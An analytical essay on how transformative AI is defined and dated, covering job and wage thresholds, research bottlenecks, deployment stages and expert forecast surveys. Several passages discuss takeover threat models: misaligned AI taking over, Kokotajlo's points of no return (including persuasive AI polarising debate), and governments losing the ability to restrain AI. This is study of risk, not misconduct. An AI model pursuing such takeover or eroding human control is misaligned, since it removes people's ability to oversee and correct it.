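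Physical work disrupts the order of the lower thresholds. A country of geniuses could design a harvester but not pick fruit, and a great many of the world's full-time jobs involve farming, building or carrying things. It could therefore fail the test of being able to do half the world's jobs, even though that test ranks lower. PASTA has a similar ambiguity. An AI that did all of a physicist's calculations but still needed a technician to align the lasers would not have automated all the human work of research.

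Remote work and half of wages are hard to rank for another reason. In a study that Epoch AI cites, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of wages. If AI replaced 99% of them, it would cover about

0.99 × 46% ≈ 45.5%

of American wages, just short of half. Yet an AI could pass the halfway mark by doing many easy tasks in shops and warehouses while failing at the hardest remote jobs.

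In the comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo guesses that AI will become able to do 99% of all tasks, which needs sophisticated robots, later in the same year that it becomes able to do 99% of the remote tasks of 2023. If he is right, the choice between these two tests hardly matters. Growiec and his co-authors allow that automating manual work may take longer than automating cognitive work, which would benefit manual workers for a while.

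Cotra has since proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone, and Cotra and Lee debate it in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Such AI could keep increasing its own population if every human died. It would need to do a lot of physical work, such as running mines, power stations and chip factories, but it could be worse than people at hairdressing or law. The milestone is therefore less demanding than full automation, but a country of geniuses without robots would not meet it.

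### An AI that does 60% of tasks

Suppose an AI can do 60% of all tasks but almost no physical work. Whether it passes a 50% threshold depends on how tasks combine into jobs and how much each job pays. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes every job as a bundle of tasks. The arithmetic is easy to see in an imaginary town with three occupations.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Tasks on the list | Tasks the AI can do |
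|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 20 | $80,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Nurse | 30 | $60,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Cleaner | 50 | $30,000 | 5 | 0 |

The AI does 15 of the 25 tasks, or 60%. It can completely take over only the accountants' jobs, which are 20% of all jobs. Accountants are well paid and earn $1.6 million of the town's $4.9 million in wages, or about 33%.

The AI can also keep a nurse's records and do four other nursing tasks, but it is unclear how to count them. If half the tasks account for half the pay, the AI covers another $900,000, which brings its share of wages to 51%, just enough to pass Karnofsky's wage test. If those tasks take only a fifth of a nurse's day, and pay is divided by time, the share is 40% and the AI fails. His wording allows either method. The AI fails the test of jobs either way, because counting half of each nurse's job brings its share of jobs to only 35%.

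| Definition | Does the town's AI meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research behind one revolutionary technology | Unknown | The town has no scientists, and the result would take years to judge |
| PASTA | Unknown | The count does not show whether the AI can do research |
| Virtual professional, or 99% of remote jobs | Yes, in this town | Accountancy is the only fully remote job |
| Half of jobs, or over half of wages | No on jobs; yes or no on wages | Depends on how pay divides among a nurse's tasks |
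| Country of geniuses | Not on this evidence | Matching accountants is not enough |
| Every economically valuable task | No | Nursing and cleaning still need people |

An AI that does few tasks or jobs might also fit Karnofsky's description of surveillance and weapons, since it can still watch people.

An AI limited to remote work would probably score lower in a real economy. Epoch AI had a language model classify every task in O*NET and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. Such an AI could therefore reach 60% only on a list that divided office work more finely, like the town's list, which has twice as many tasks for accountancy as for cleaning. Remote tasks also rarely make up a whole job. In the same data, the five most important tasks were all remote in only about 13% of occupations.

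That is much lower than Dingel and Neiman's 37%, partly because they were studying what people could do from home in a pandemic. For example, patients accepted video appointments when they otherwise couldn't see a doctor at all. The quality of service that people will accept therefore determines which jobs count as remote, and so affects whether an AI passes a test based on remote jobs.

### Bottlenecks in research

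All the definitions based on ability leave open whether AI with that ability would have the expected effect. The best-developed doubts are about research, where hopes for AI are highest. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

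A simplified example shows how these interact. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which six go on reading, calculating and planning and four on experiments, and that none of the steps can overlap. If AI takes over a share s of the time and works A times as fast as people, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/A).

If the AI takes over six of the project's ten years of work (s = 0.6) and does it at ten times human speed (A = 10), the project takes 4.6 years, a speedup factor of about 2.2. Making the AI another hundred times faster (A = 1,000) shortens the project only to about four years, a factor of 2.5. If the AI instead stays at ten times human speed but takes over nine of the ten years of work (s = 0.9), the project takes 1.9 years, a factor of more than 5.

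This is why Jones thinks covering many tasks matters more than extraordinary intelligence at a few. Agrawal and colleagues report that he finds limits on the speed of innovation even with unlimited AI intelligence, because physical experiments, regulatory approval and user adoption all take time. His argument is a strong objection to using the country of geniuses as a threshold, since that definition specifies exceptional minds but not laboratories. It is a weaker objection to PASTA, which requires AI to do all the human work of research, though that research would still have to wait for cells to grow.

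*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, makes a historical argument for the same view. Standard economic models predict that more researchers bring more growth, but the paper points out that the economy has already added a great many researchers. It also predicts that people will keep running into barriers when they try to use ideas. However, the number of human researchers has never grown nearly as fast as people could copy software.

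### Could a feedback loop break through?

Karnofsky replies to such doubts by noting that new ideas have always depended on human minds, and the human population grows slowly. He argues that PASTA would remove this limit, because AI researchers could find cheaper ways to make more AI researchers, who would then have more ideas. Today's AI cannot sustain this cycle without people. If it could, he thinks research would accelerate explosively, even if the systems never became cleverer than humans.

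The loop answers the objection that human minds are scarce. Whether it also answers Jones's argument depends on what is scarce once minds are plentiful. If each discovery needs one unit of thought and one unit of laboratory capacity, adding AI researchers speeds up discovery proportionally until all the laboratory capacity is in use. Adding more after that has no effect. The loop can restart if the AIs build more laboratories, but its speed then depends on how fast robots can build and equip them. Growiec and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy. In their model of a world with TAI, the slowest-growing essential input is physical capital, such as computers and robots, and long-run output grows at the same rate as that capital.

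So a shortage of equipment slows the loop but does not stop it. Delays with other causes are harder to shorten, since a thousand extra laboratories would not make a ten-year study of a drug's effects finish early. AI might find ways to avoid the study. One paper in the conference volume, by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, describes algorithms that turn scientists' hunches into hypotheses and their experience into experiments. Agrawal and his co-editors suggest that this could speed up discovery in ways that Jones's analysis might not fully capture. Better methods would reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but no one knows by how much.

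AI research is the most plausible place for the loop to begin, because so much of it happens on computers. In a debate with Kokotajlo and Erdil, Cotra argued that AI could speed up this field without learning new skills as flexibly as people do, since companies could train it directly on the engineering work. Erdil thought lasting weaknesses could well prevent AI from fully automating AI research or greatly speeding up progress in chips. Their disagreement was about AI's abilities rather than constraints from laboratories or regulators.

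### The same gap in the wider economy

Epoch AI's study of remote work shows how much AI's economic effect can vary when its abilities stay fixed. The study assumes that AI can do all remote tasks, that the supply of remote workers grows 100- to 1,000-fold, and that half of the displaced workers move to other work. The result depends on σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another.

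If σ is 0.5, the economy roughly doubles. The earlier formula for weak links gives nearly the same answer. Free and unlimited remote work, at 34% of the economy, multiplies output by 1/0.66, or about 1.5. Half of the displaced workers move into the remaining jobs, which increases the workforce there by about 26%, so output rises by a factor of about 1.5 × 1.26, or 1.9. If σ is 10, the economy grows more than tenfold. Over a decade, a doubling means growth of about 7% a year and a tenfold rise means about 26%, so the same AI would miss Cotra's growth threshold if σ is 0.5 and meet it if σ is 10.

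The study considers the larger effect more likely, partly because US output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2020, even though about a third of American workers switched to working from home during the pandemic. It acknowledges that many of those jobs may already have been suitable for home working, and that official figures may have missed a fall in quality. Another weakness is that farms, hospitals and warehouses stayed open. The pandemic showed that many office workers did not need the office, but it is little evidence of how an economy would perform with unlimited office work and too few nurses.

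Inferring AI's effects from its abilities is safest for full automation, because no human task can then remain a bottleneck. Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from accessory work, which is not. In his model of AGI that can do all valuable work, the economy automates every bottleneck as computing power expands, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Some accessory work may still be done only by people. *What Will Remain for People to Do* also concludes that some paid work would survive, so even the most demanding test of ability does not guarantee that machines will do every job.

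A threshold this high gives the least warning, however, since AI could transform research or whole industries long before it could do everything. People can also easily endorse it without accepting what it implies. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel at which some people expected that within five years AI would do everything the best human experts can do, and that it would then create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten. When she asked how both could be true, they questioned what AGI meant and suggested that it more or less existed already.

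## When an AI counts: capability, use, effect and the point of no return

Even people who agree on a yardstick and a threshold can give dates for TAI that are decades apart, depending on whether they look for an ability or for its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. This is possible because AI researchers usually forecast AI's capabilities, while economists usually forecast its economic effects.

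### Three stages and the evidence for them

A review for the American research organisation RAND divides the arrival of advanced AI into three stages. In the first, at least one system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, widely used products or ways of working include that capability. In the third, society begins to change as AI has large, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

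Each stage requires different evidence. Tests can show that a capability exists, but they work best for narrow tasks. A laboratory may find it hard to show that a system can do a whole job, so even the earliest stage may have no clear date. Sales, user numbers and surveys of firms show deployment. Evidence that society has changed comes mainly from economic statistics, which are published after a delay and do not show how much of the change AI caused.

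The gaps between stages can be long. Factories began using electricity decades before it made them more productive. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, partly because software spreads so fast. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. That shows a short gap between capability and use, but the long delay with electricity came after factories had begun using it, so quick uptake is weak evidence of how soon productivity will rise. Their other reason is that a sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. This applies to the later gap, though nobody can test it yet.

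A company may also be unable to deploy a capability it already has because of laws, rivalry between countries or a shortage of chips. In his research on take-off for Open Philanthropy, Davidson says that AI "could readily automate" a share of tasks only if it is capable enough and people can run enough copies to replace every human who does them. Suppose an AI can do a job that employs 50 million people, but the world's chips can run only a million copies, each as productive as one person. The AI could replace 2% of the workers. If the number of copies doubled every year, it would take between five and six years to replace them all.

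Cotra's growth threshold assumes full use, so on her definition TAI could exist while regulators still kept it out of hospitals and banks.

Some proposals use an even earlier measure, the amount of computation used to train a system. Regulators can observe this more easily than a system's abilities, but equal amounts of computation can produce very different systems, and developers can stay just under a limit. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat training computation as a supplement to their stages.

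The best stage to watch depends on the decision. A system that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous before many people use it, so security measures should respond to capability. Education and employment policy can wait for evidence from the labour market. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

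### What "precipitates" requires

Karnofsky's definition covers AI that "precipitates" a transition, but that verb leaves unclear which of these stages matters. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has helped run large surveys of AI researchers, gives an example of the difficulty. Suppose the best AI in year 0 would transform the world in ten years if AI progress then stopped. But progress continues, and the best AI in year 1 needs only one year to do the same, so the transition happens in year 2.

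The newer AI precipitated the transition, in the ordinary sense of the word. But the older AI was capable of it, and would have done it by year 10 if nobody had built a successor. If only the actual cause counts, whether the older AI is transformative depends on whether engineers went on to build the newer one. Stein-Perlman finds it odd that the answer depends on the rest of the world as well as on the system itself.

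If being capable of causing the transition is enough, both systems qualify, and TAI arrived in year 0. Some forecasters believe that existing AI would eventually transform the world even without further progress, though they expect later systems to do it much sooner. On this reading, they have to say that TAI is already here. That may surprise anyone who takes it to describe the world today, since these forecasters could expect most of the effects to come from systems that nobody has built yet.

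A time limit would remove some of the ambiguity. A definition could count an AI as transformative if it would cause the transition within a certain number of years without further AI progress. With a limit of ten years, TAI arrives in year 0 of the example, and with a limit of five, in year 1. The limit would be arbitrary but explicit. People still could not check whether an AI met the definition unless progress actually stopped.

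The phrase "without further progress" is also ambiguous. It could rule out all further progress, or only progress by human researchers. Under the second reading, if an AI could design its own successors, everything they do would count towards whether it is transformative. An AI that did nothing well except AI research might then qualify years before any system existed that was useful to the rest of the economy.

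### Settled by 1810

A transition may also become inevitable long before most of it happens. In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's note on its definition, Muehlhauser suggests the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution "may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810". He thinks developments in AI over the next few decades could settle the future in the same way, before most of their effects occur.

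In 1810, steam was adding almost nothing to British growth, so nobody could have seen the coming transformation in the economic figures. Two people who accept every figure in Muehlhauser's chart could still date the transformation differently. Someone who dates it from when its outcome was settled might choose 1810, while someone who waits for worldwide gains in income would choose a date several decades later.

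Muehlhauser's remark is a suggestion, and it would be hard to turn into a test because "essentially guaranteed" is a matter of probability. Suppose the chance of lasting industrial growth was 50% in 1780, 90% in 1810 and 99% in 1850. The date would then depend on how high a chance counts as a guarantee, and historians cannot measure such chances because they cannot run the century again. His idea also differs from the practically irreversible change that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require, because it concerns whether anyone could still have prevented a change that was mostly in the future, rather than whether anyone could undo one that had already happened.

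### Has software already done it?

If a transition can have many causes, software from before the current AI boom might already qualify as transformative AI. The writer Magnus Vinding raised this objection to Karnofsky. By some datings, the Industrial Revolution lasted from about 1760 to 1840, and the world economy almost tripled in those 80 years, growing about 1.4% a year. Between 1940 and 2020, also 80 years, it grew about thirtyfold, or 4.3% a year. In that later period, the Soviet Union also collapsed, China rose, and the United Nations and the European Union were founded. Vinding calls these decades the Age of the Computer. He argues that they plausibly changed the world's course as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that the software of the time plausibly precipitated the change.

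His argument works well against the phrase "comparable to the Industrial Revolution", since it shows again how much depends on the period chosen. It works less well for the claim about software. One of Vinding's own figures is that the world economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, when few firms owned a computer. Crafts's estimate for computers and telecommunications in the United States, 0.68 percentage points of growth a year between 1974 and 1990, allows a rough check. If they had added that much everywhere for all 80 years, their contribution would have multiplied output by

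1.0068^80 ≈ 1.7,

which leaves a factor of more than 17 for everything else. Growth accounting can miss indirect benefits, but they would have to be enormous to make software the main cause.

Vinding describes software as only one component among several, though a necessary and even a major one. He objects that the short definition doesn't specify how large a part is enough. Karnofsky's longer list helps by requiring that a technology get most of the credit for the transition or be its main driver. Software up to 2020 would probably fail that test.

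Using a growth rate instead of the comparison does not settle the matter either. Vinding imagines that world growth rises tenfold while software's share of the economy stays the same. Cotra's definition requires software to cause the acceleration, and it gives no clear answer here because software would be one of several things the growth could not happen without. He also describes the opposite case, in which growth could fall to 1% a year for 150 years, after which AI might fix humanity's values permanently. Output would then be only about four and a half times its starting level, yet permanently fixed values are one of the outcomes that people who worry about TAI fear most.

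Karnofsky agreed that the concept was vague and said he would not give it to professional forecasters as it stood. But he thought it referred to something important, and he had not seen a better way to describe it. He expected most people to get a fairly good idea of what he meant from Cotra's definition, which has a footnote allowing for AI that transforms the world without the stated effect on growth.

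Vinding was not persuaded. He asked why the term was suitable for estimating the year in which TAI would be developed if it was too vague for a forecast that could be checked. The question is fair, because a vague term may be good enough for a funder but cannot support a precise probability for a particular year unless the forecaster says what would make the forecast wrong.

### A process with no date

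Some people think it is a mistake to look for a date when TAI arrives. They regard TAI as a gradual process, driven by better systems and wider use, and think its beginning and end will be clear only in hindsight. If AI eventually took over every job, the last few thousand people would lose theirs at the end of a long series of changes, and no single day would mark TAI's arrival.

One version of this view, from 2023, treats the original ChatGPT as the transformative system because it started a period of faster change. It holds that AI can transform society without being very advanced, as long as it has enough unused potential to keep firms finding applications until the next improvement arrives. A rise in productivity growth from 2% to 4% a year could be enough if it lasted five to ten years. Output would then be about 10% higher after five years than otherwise, and 21% higher after ten.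 Such a gain would compare well with Britain's first fifty years of industrial growth but fall short of the eventual rise in living standards.

The process view is right that a transformation does not happen on a single day, but it can still be placed within a range of dates. Historians can say that the Industrial Revolution had not begun in 1650 and was far advanced by 1900. A range is enough for most purposes, and two ranges can disagree as much as two dates. The process view also makes it very easy to announce that a transformation has begun before the evidence is in. The 2023 argument itself allowed that AI might go through another winter, a long period in which progress and investment largely stop. If that happened, the announcement that ChatGPT had started a transformation would have been wrong.

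### The point of no return

People who worry about losing control of AI want a date because they need to know how long they have to act. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He wrote the post because the question kept coming up in conversations about careers. If AIs will rule the world in fifteen years but nobody will be able to prevent it after five, a ten-year plan to prevent it is useless.

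Kokotajlo gives three examples of how this could happen before any AI holds political power:

- A laboratory has built a superhuman AI and is keeping it contained, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals people intend. Competitors will soon release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AIs are at work in the economy. They are improving faster than the methods for making them safe, and so much money depends on them that politicians will not slow them down.
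- AI is good at persuasion and not much else. It has made public debate so partisan that governments and AI companies no longer listen to warnings.

As these examples show, the point of no return has no fixed place among the three stages. It comes before deployment in the laboratory example and as a result of deployment in the economic example. In the persuasion example, society has already changed, but AI has not come close to matching people at most tasks. The possibility of losing control while growth looks normal is also central to Kokotajlo's case against using GDP.

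The idea also applies to risks other than AI. Kokotajlo quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. Ord had already argued for thinking about when people can still act rather than when the disaster happens. His example was climate change, whose effects come long after the emissions that cause them.

One critic objected that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do, not only on the state of the world. A dropped ball, for example, is moving at 9.8 metres a second after one second and at 19.6 after two. If the only available net breaks at speeds above 9.8 metres a second, the point of no return comes after one second. If the net can withstand twice that speed, it comes after two. It would therefore be circular to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy.

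Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had always meant the term to be relative to a particular group and its current influence. Different groups therefore have different points of no return, so a government that can close data centres may still have time to act after independent researchers no longer do. The point can also never lie in the past, however much influence a group has already lost, because the definition counts only what remains. Kokotajlo also accepts that a group may lose influence gradually over several years. In that case a date is only a convenient approximation, and the critic doubted that there would really be any moment worth singling out.

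Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies the idea of a point of no return to governments and asks what could leave them unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He identifies the spread of AI hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as likely routes. Inspectors cannot watch chips that are everywhere. Better algorithms let developers build the same system with fewer chips, so a dangerous project could become small enough to hide. Once people have copied a released model, no government can recall every copy. Barnett thinks governments may be unable to tell when they reach the point of no return, so he recommends acting early, while it is still fairly easy to keep the option of restraining AI open.

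Political will is harder to fit into such a definition. A commenter on *AI timelines and points of no return* describes a "soft" point of no return, after which people could in theory still switch AI systems off but countries lack the will to do so. The commenter objects that political will can disappear and come back, so its absence does not show that the loss is permanent. Kokotajlo's economic example has the same weakness. Politicians who refuse to slow AI down during a boom might change their minds after an accident, and the point of no return would have passed only if the accident came too late to matter.

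### Ord's threshold and the hikers

In 2026 Ord proposed a broader threshold for TAI, the point at which AI is capable enough to bring about dramatic changes to civilisation. For example, AI might be able to take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that is, if it pursued goals its makers did not intend. It might instead have made half of all people permanently unemployable or doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. Ord chose this level because he thinks it matters most for planning. Many projects need to produce results before such changes, which would probably disrupt any that did so later.

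The examples measure very different things. Being able to take over is a capability, and an AI might have it without using it, so the world could look much as it does now. The other two examples require effects that have already happened. The three also differ in how demanding they are. If total factor productivity measures technological progress, a doubling falls short of the three- to fivefold rise that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors require, while an AI able to overpower humanity would satisfy almost anyone's idea of transformative.

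Ord joins his examples with "or", so the first one reached would be enough for AI to count as transformative. His own forecast, whose likely dates span almost a century, is instead for AI that could take over if misaligned and is also doubling the rate of progress. If AI became able to take over in 2032 and doubled the rate of progress in 2040, TAI would arrive in 2032 under the "or" wording and in 2040 under the forecast's wording.

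A critic pointed out that AI could reach some of these milestones without reaching others, and that each milestone is vague. People might argue for years about whether AI could take over, just as they already argue about whether AGI exists. It is also unclear how to tell permanently unemployable people from those who are merely unemployed. The critic expected the milestones to become less useful as AI approached them.

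Ord accepted that his examples were vague and that one could be met without the others, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the deadline for preparing, for instance by making AI safe or pausing its development. A forecaster who used a clearer test, such as AI that can replace 99% of current remote jobs, would also have to forecast how the date AI passes the test relates to that deadline. The result of the clearer test can also depend on irrelevant details. Perhaps 1% of remote jobs will always go to people because the law requires a responsible human or because clients want a personal relationship. AI would then never pass the test, even if it had long been able to take over the world.

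Ord defends vague terms in general by comparing AI forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising into the clouds. As they climb, they notice a faint haze, which slowly thickens until they can see only a few metres ahead. Later the air clears, and they all agree that they are above the cloud. They can't say when they entered it, but the word "cloud" was still useful because it helped them plan to rope themselves together where visibility was poor and to bring cameras for the view from above. In the analogy, the cloud is human-level AI and the clear air above it is superintelligence. Ord concedes that such words help most when the hikers are planning their route and least when they are in the haze.

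The comparison is convincing for planning, because hikers can pack a rope without knowing exactly when they will use it. But a law that imposes duties on the makers of transformative AI needs something close to an exact moment, because a company must know whether the law applies to it. The comparison also leaves out the irreversibility that makes the deadline urgent, since hikers can turn back at any point if the weather looks bad.

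### Which large effect comes first

Stein-Perlman suspects that forecasting any one threshold may be the wrong exercise. For some decisions, it may be more useful to know in what order AI will gain lesser abilities, and how far apart. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers the same question for AI's effects. It lists economic, scientific and political changes, threats to humanity's existence, and "epistemic" changes in how people find information and make decisions. It then sketches three paths AI could take. The table adds what each path would probably mean for other authors' thresholds.

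| Path | What happens first | Growth threshold | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence | Met late, if at all | Could pass before the public notices anything |
| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up many industries and most research, while large numbers of people lose their jobs | Could be met before any intelligence explosion | Could pass gradually, as in Kokotajlo's economic example |
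| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people learn, decide and coordinate | Not met at first | Could come sooner if AI misleads people, or later if it helps them cooperate |

The order matters because each change alters the world in which the next one arrives. On the silent path, institutions would face superintelligence much as they are today, so Forethought would prioritise preparing to automate safety research and perhaps a coordinated slowdown. On the economic path, AI would already be a major political issue, different groups might hold power, and people would have learned by trial and error how to handle AI systems about as capable as themselves. On the epistemic path, governments might understand their situation either far better or far worse than anyone can today.

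The amount of warning a single threshold gives therefore depends on the path. Someone who watched only economic growth would get plenty of warning on the economic path and perhaps none on the silent one. Someone who watched only for human-level AI might miss an epistemic change that Forethought thinks could eventually be as important as literacy or liberal democracy.

Forethought treats preparing only for the most powerful systems, on the grounds that only they matter in the end, as a bet on something close to the silent path. The bet makes sense if AI will advance too quickly for anything else to change first, or if work on that path is unusually valuable because so few other people would be doing it. Forethought finds neither reason compelling. Today's systems already seem close to being able to cause large changes, and technology rarely advances in sudden jumps. Still, Forethought does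 not think the bet is clearly wrong, and it is more confident that the order of changes matters than about what the order will be.

Which threshold AI crosses first may depend partly on what people decide to build. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and suggests that funders and developers could make it less likely by speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate.

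## How the choice of threshold moves forecasts

Two people who give different dates for transformative AI may disagree about the future, or they may be forecasting different events. Comparing the dates that similar groups give under two definitions helps show how much the definition moves the forecast, while differences among people who answer the same question come from their beliefs.

### Similar researchers, two definitions

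The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when they expect two closely related events. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,714 of them gave dates for HLMI, the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 gave dates for the full automation of labour. The second event arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both events, respondents were told to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

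The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
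|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In every round, the researchers put full automation more than half a century after HLMI, a gap that the definitions do not justify. An occupation is a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or only slightly later.

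Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two forecasts differ. They point out that only people asked the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a very hard job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

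Sarma and colleagues explain the later date differently, saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would be a good reason for a long gap, but the question explicitly excluded adoption. Respondents may have considered it anyway.

The way a question is framed can move the forecast date by many years, even when the definition stays the same. In the AI Impacts surveys, a randomly chosen half of the respondents named the years by which they thought an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). In 2023, the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away under the first framing and 34 years away under the second.

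The survey's dates also depend on statistical choices. Each respondent supplied three pairs of years and probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, which need not be the date the middle respondent would give. Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2100. Their average curve stays at 50% from 2030 to 2100, so a small change in either person's confidence could move the headline date by decades. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment.

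The newer figures also have limits. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. The answers predate all the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

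### One forecaster, two events

One person's forecast can change with the definition of transformative AI. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, the researcher Matthew Barnett gave a median estimate of 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less, until AI has abilities sufficient for economic growth of 30% a year. His median for growth actually reaching 30% was 20 years or slightly more. He was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would push growth that high.

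The doubt about growth delays the median in a way that a short calculation makes clear. Suppose that growth follows immediately if it follows at all, and that Barnett is 75% sure it will. The chance of 30% growth by a given year is then

P(growth) = 0.75 × P(ability).

For the chance of explosive growth to reach 50%, the chance that AI has the ability must reach 0.5 / 0.75, or about 67%. Barnett's median for growth is therefore the year by which he is two-thirds sure of the ability, and any delay between ability and growth would make it later. A forecaster who expected human-level AI as soon as Barnett does, but was only 40% sure that growth would follow, would have no median date for explosive growth, because her probability could never reach 50%.

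### One definition, three forecasters

In their 2023 debate, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil all used the same definition, which was replacing 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, about four years away, and Erdil's was about 40 years away. Erdil later said on Epoch AI's podcast that neighbouring forecasts differed by a factor of about three, which places Cotra's at roughly 13 years.

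The three debaters' waiting times therefore still differed tenfold after they had agreed on the event. The AI Impacts survey of the same year put HLMI 24 years away and full automation 93, a factor of about four. People's beliefs thus mattered more than the wording when measured by ratio, but less when measured in years, since the two survey dates are 69 years apart and Kokotajlo's and Erdil's are only 36 apart. The two sources are not quite comparable, because AI Impacts averaged the answers of hundreds of people, which hides how much they disagreed, and three debaters cannot represent a whole field.

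The three forecasts also overlapped more than one would guess from their medians, because each forecaster spread the probability over many years, with a peak fairly early and a long tail of later dates. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later, while Erdil told Epoch AI in 2025 that his estimate had fallen from 40 years to about 30. But Erdil recalled the question as being about any job that people could in principle do remotely, which is broader than the jobs that were already fully remote in 2023. His two estimates may therefore be for different events, so the difference between them may not reflect only a change of mind.

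Erdil expects a long wait because he thinks most jobs depend on skills that nearly everyone has, such as carrying out a plan and adjusting it when something goes wrong. If people differ little in a skill, evolution has probably refined it for a long time, and it is likely to be hard to automate. Chess ability, by contrast, varies widely. Erdil estimates that chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power and software progress, combined, to rise from an average club player's level to a world champion's, which suggests that evolution never selected for chess. On this view, rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will soon be able to run a shop. Erdil accepts that this is only a tendency, and his argument gives no estimate of how many years the ordinary skills will take.

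He gives more weight to revenue. In 2023 he thought the leading AI companies might need ten years to earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year. By 2025 he expected them to do so in 2028 or 2029. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026 at $47 billion, so even the revised forecast now looks cautious for the $30 billion mark. Wiblin says the events of 2026 shortened his own forecast by about a year.

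Wiblin also lists four uncertainties that he thinks separate people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from people who expect it 15 to 25 years from now:

- how many different skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people;
- whether current methods leave out some essential ability, such as learning from very few examples;
- how far training on work that a computer can check, such as coding, improves AI at work with no clear right answer;
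- how much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research after AI had taken over the researchers' jobs.

No definition would settle any of these. On the last, Wiblin thinks a company that replaced all its staff with AI might only double its rate of progress or increase it twentyfold.

### Asking economists about a given level of AI

A survey can also specify how good AI becomes and then ask what happens to the economy. Karger and colleagues did this with 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes two of the scenarios. Under moderate progress, AI can run research laboratories with some human help by 2030 and complete complex projects with supervision. Under rapid progress, it does years of research in days and can act as independently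 as a chief executive. On average, the economists gave moderate progress a 47% chance and rapid progress a 14% chance.

About 61.9% of working-age Americans now have a job or are looking for one. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected that share to fall to 59.3% by 2030, which would put it below 60% for the first time in more than fifty years. Chivers (2026) reports in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that the fastest scenarios could raise GDP growth to levels not seen since the Second World War.

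A fall of 2.6 percentage points is large for labour statistics but small given how capable the AI in the scenario is. That AI would probably count as transformative by the standard of Amodei's geniuses, but the forecast fall is far short of a threshold of half of all jobs lost. The economists could accept the scenario in full and still expect nearly everyone who works now to be working in 2030. However, the forecast ends in 2030, which leaves firms little time to reorganise around the new systems.

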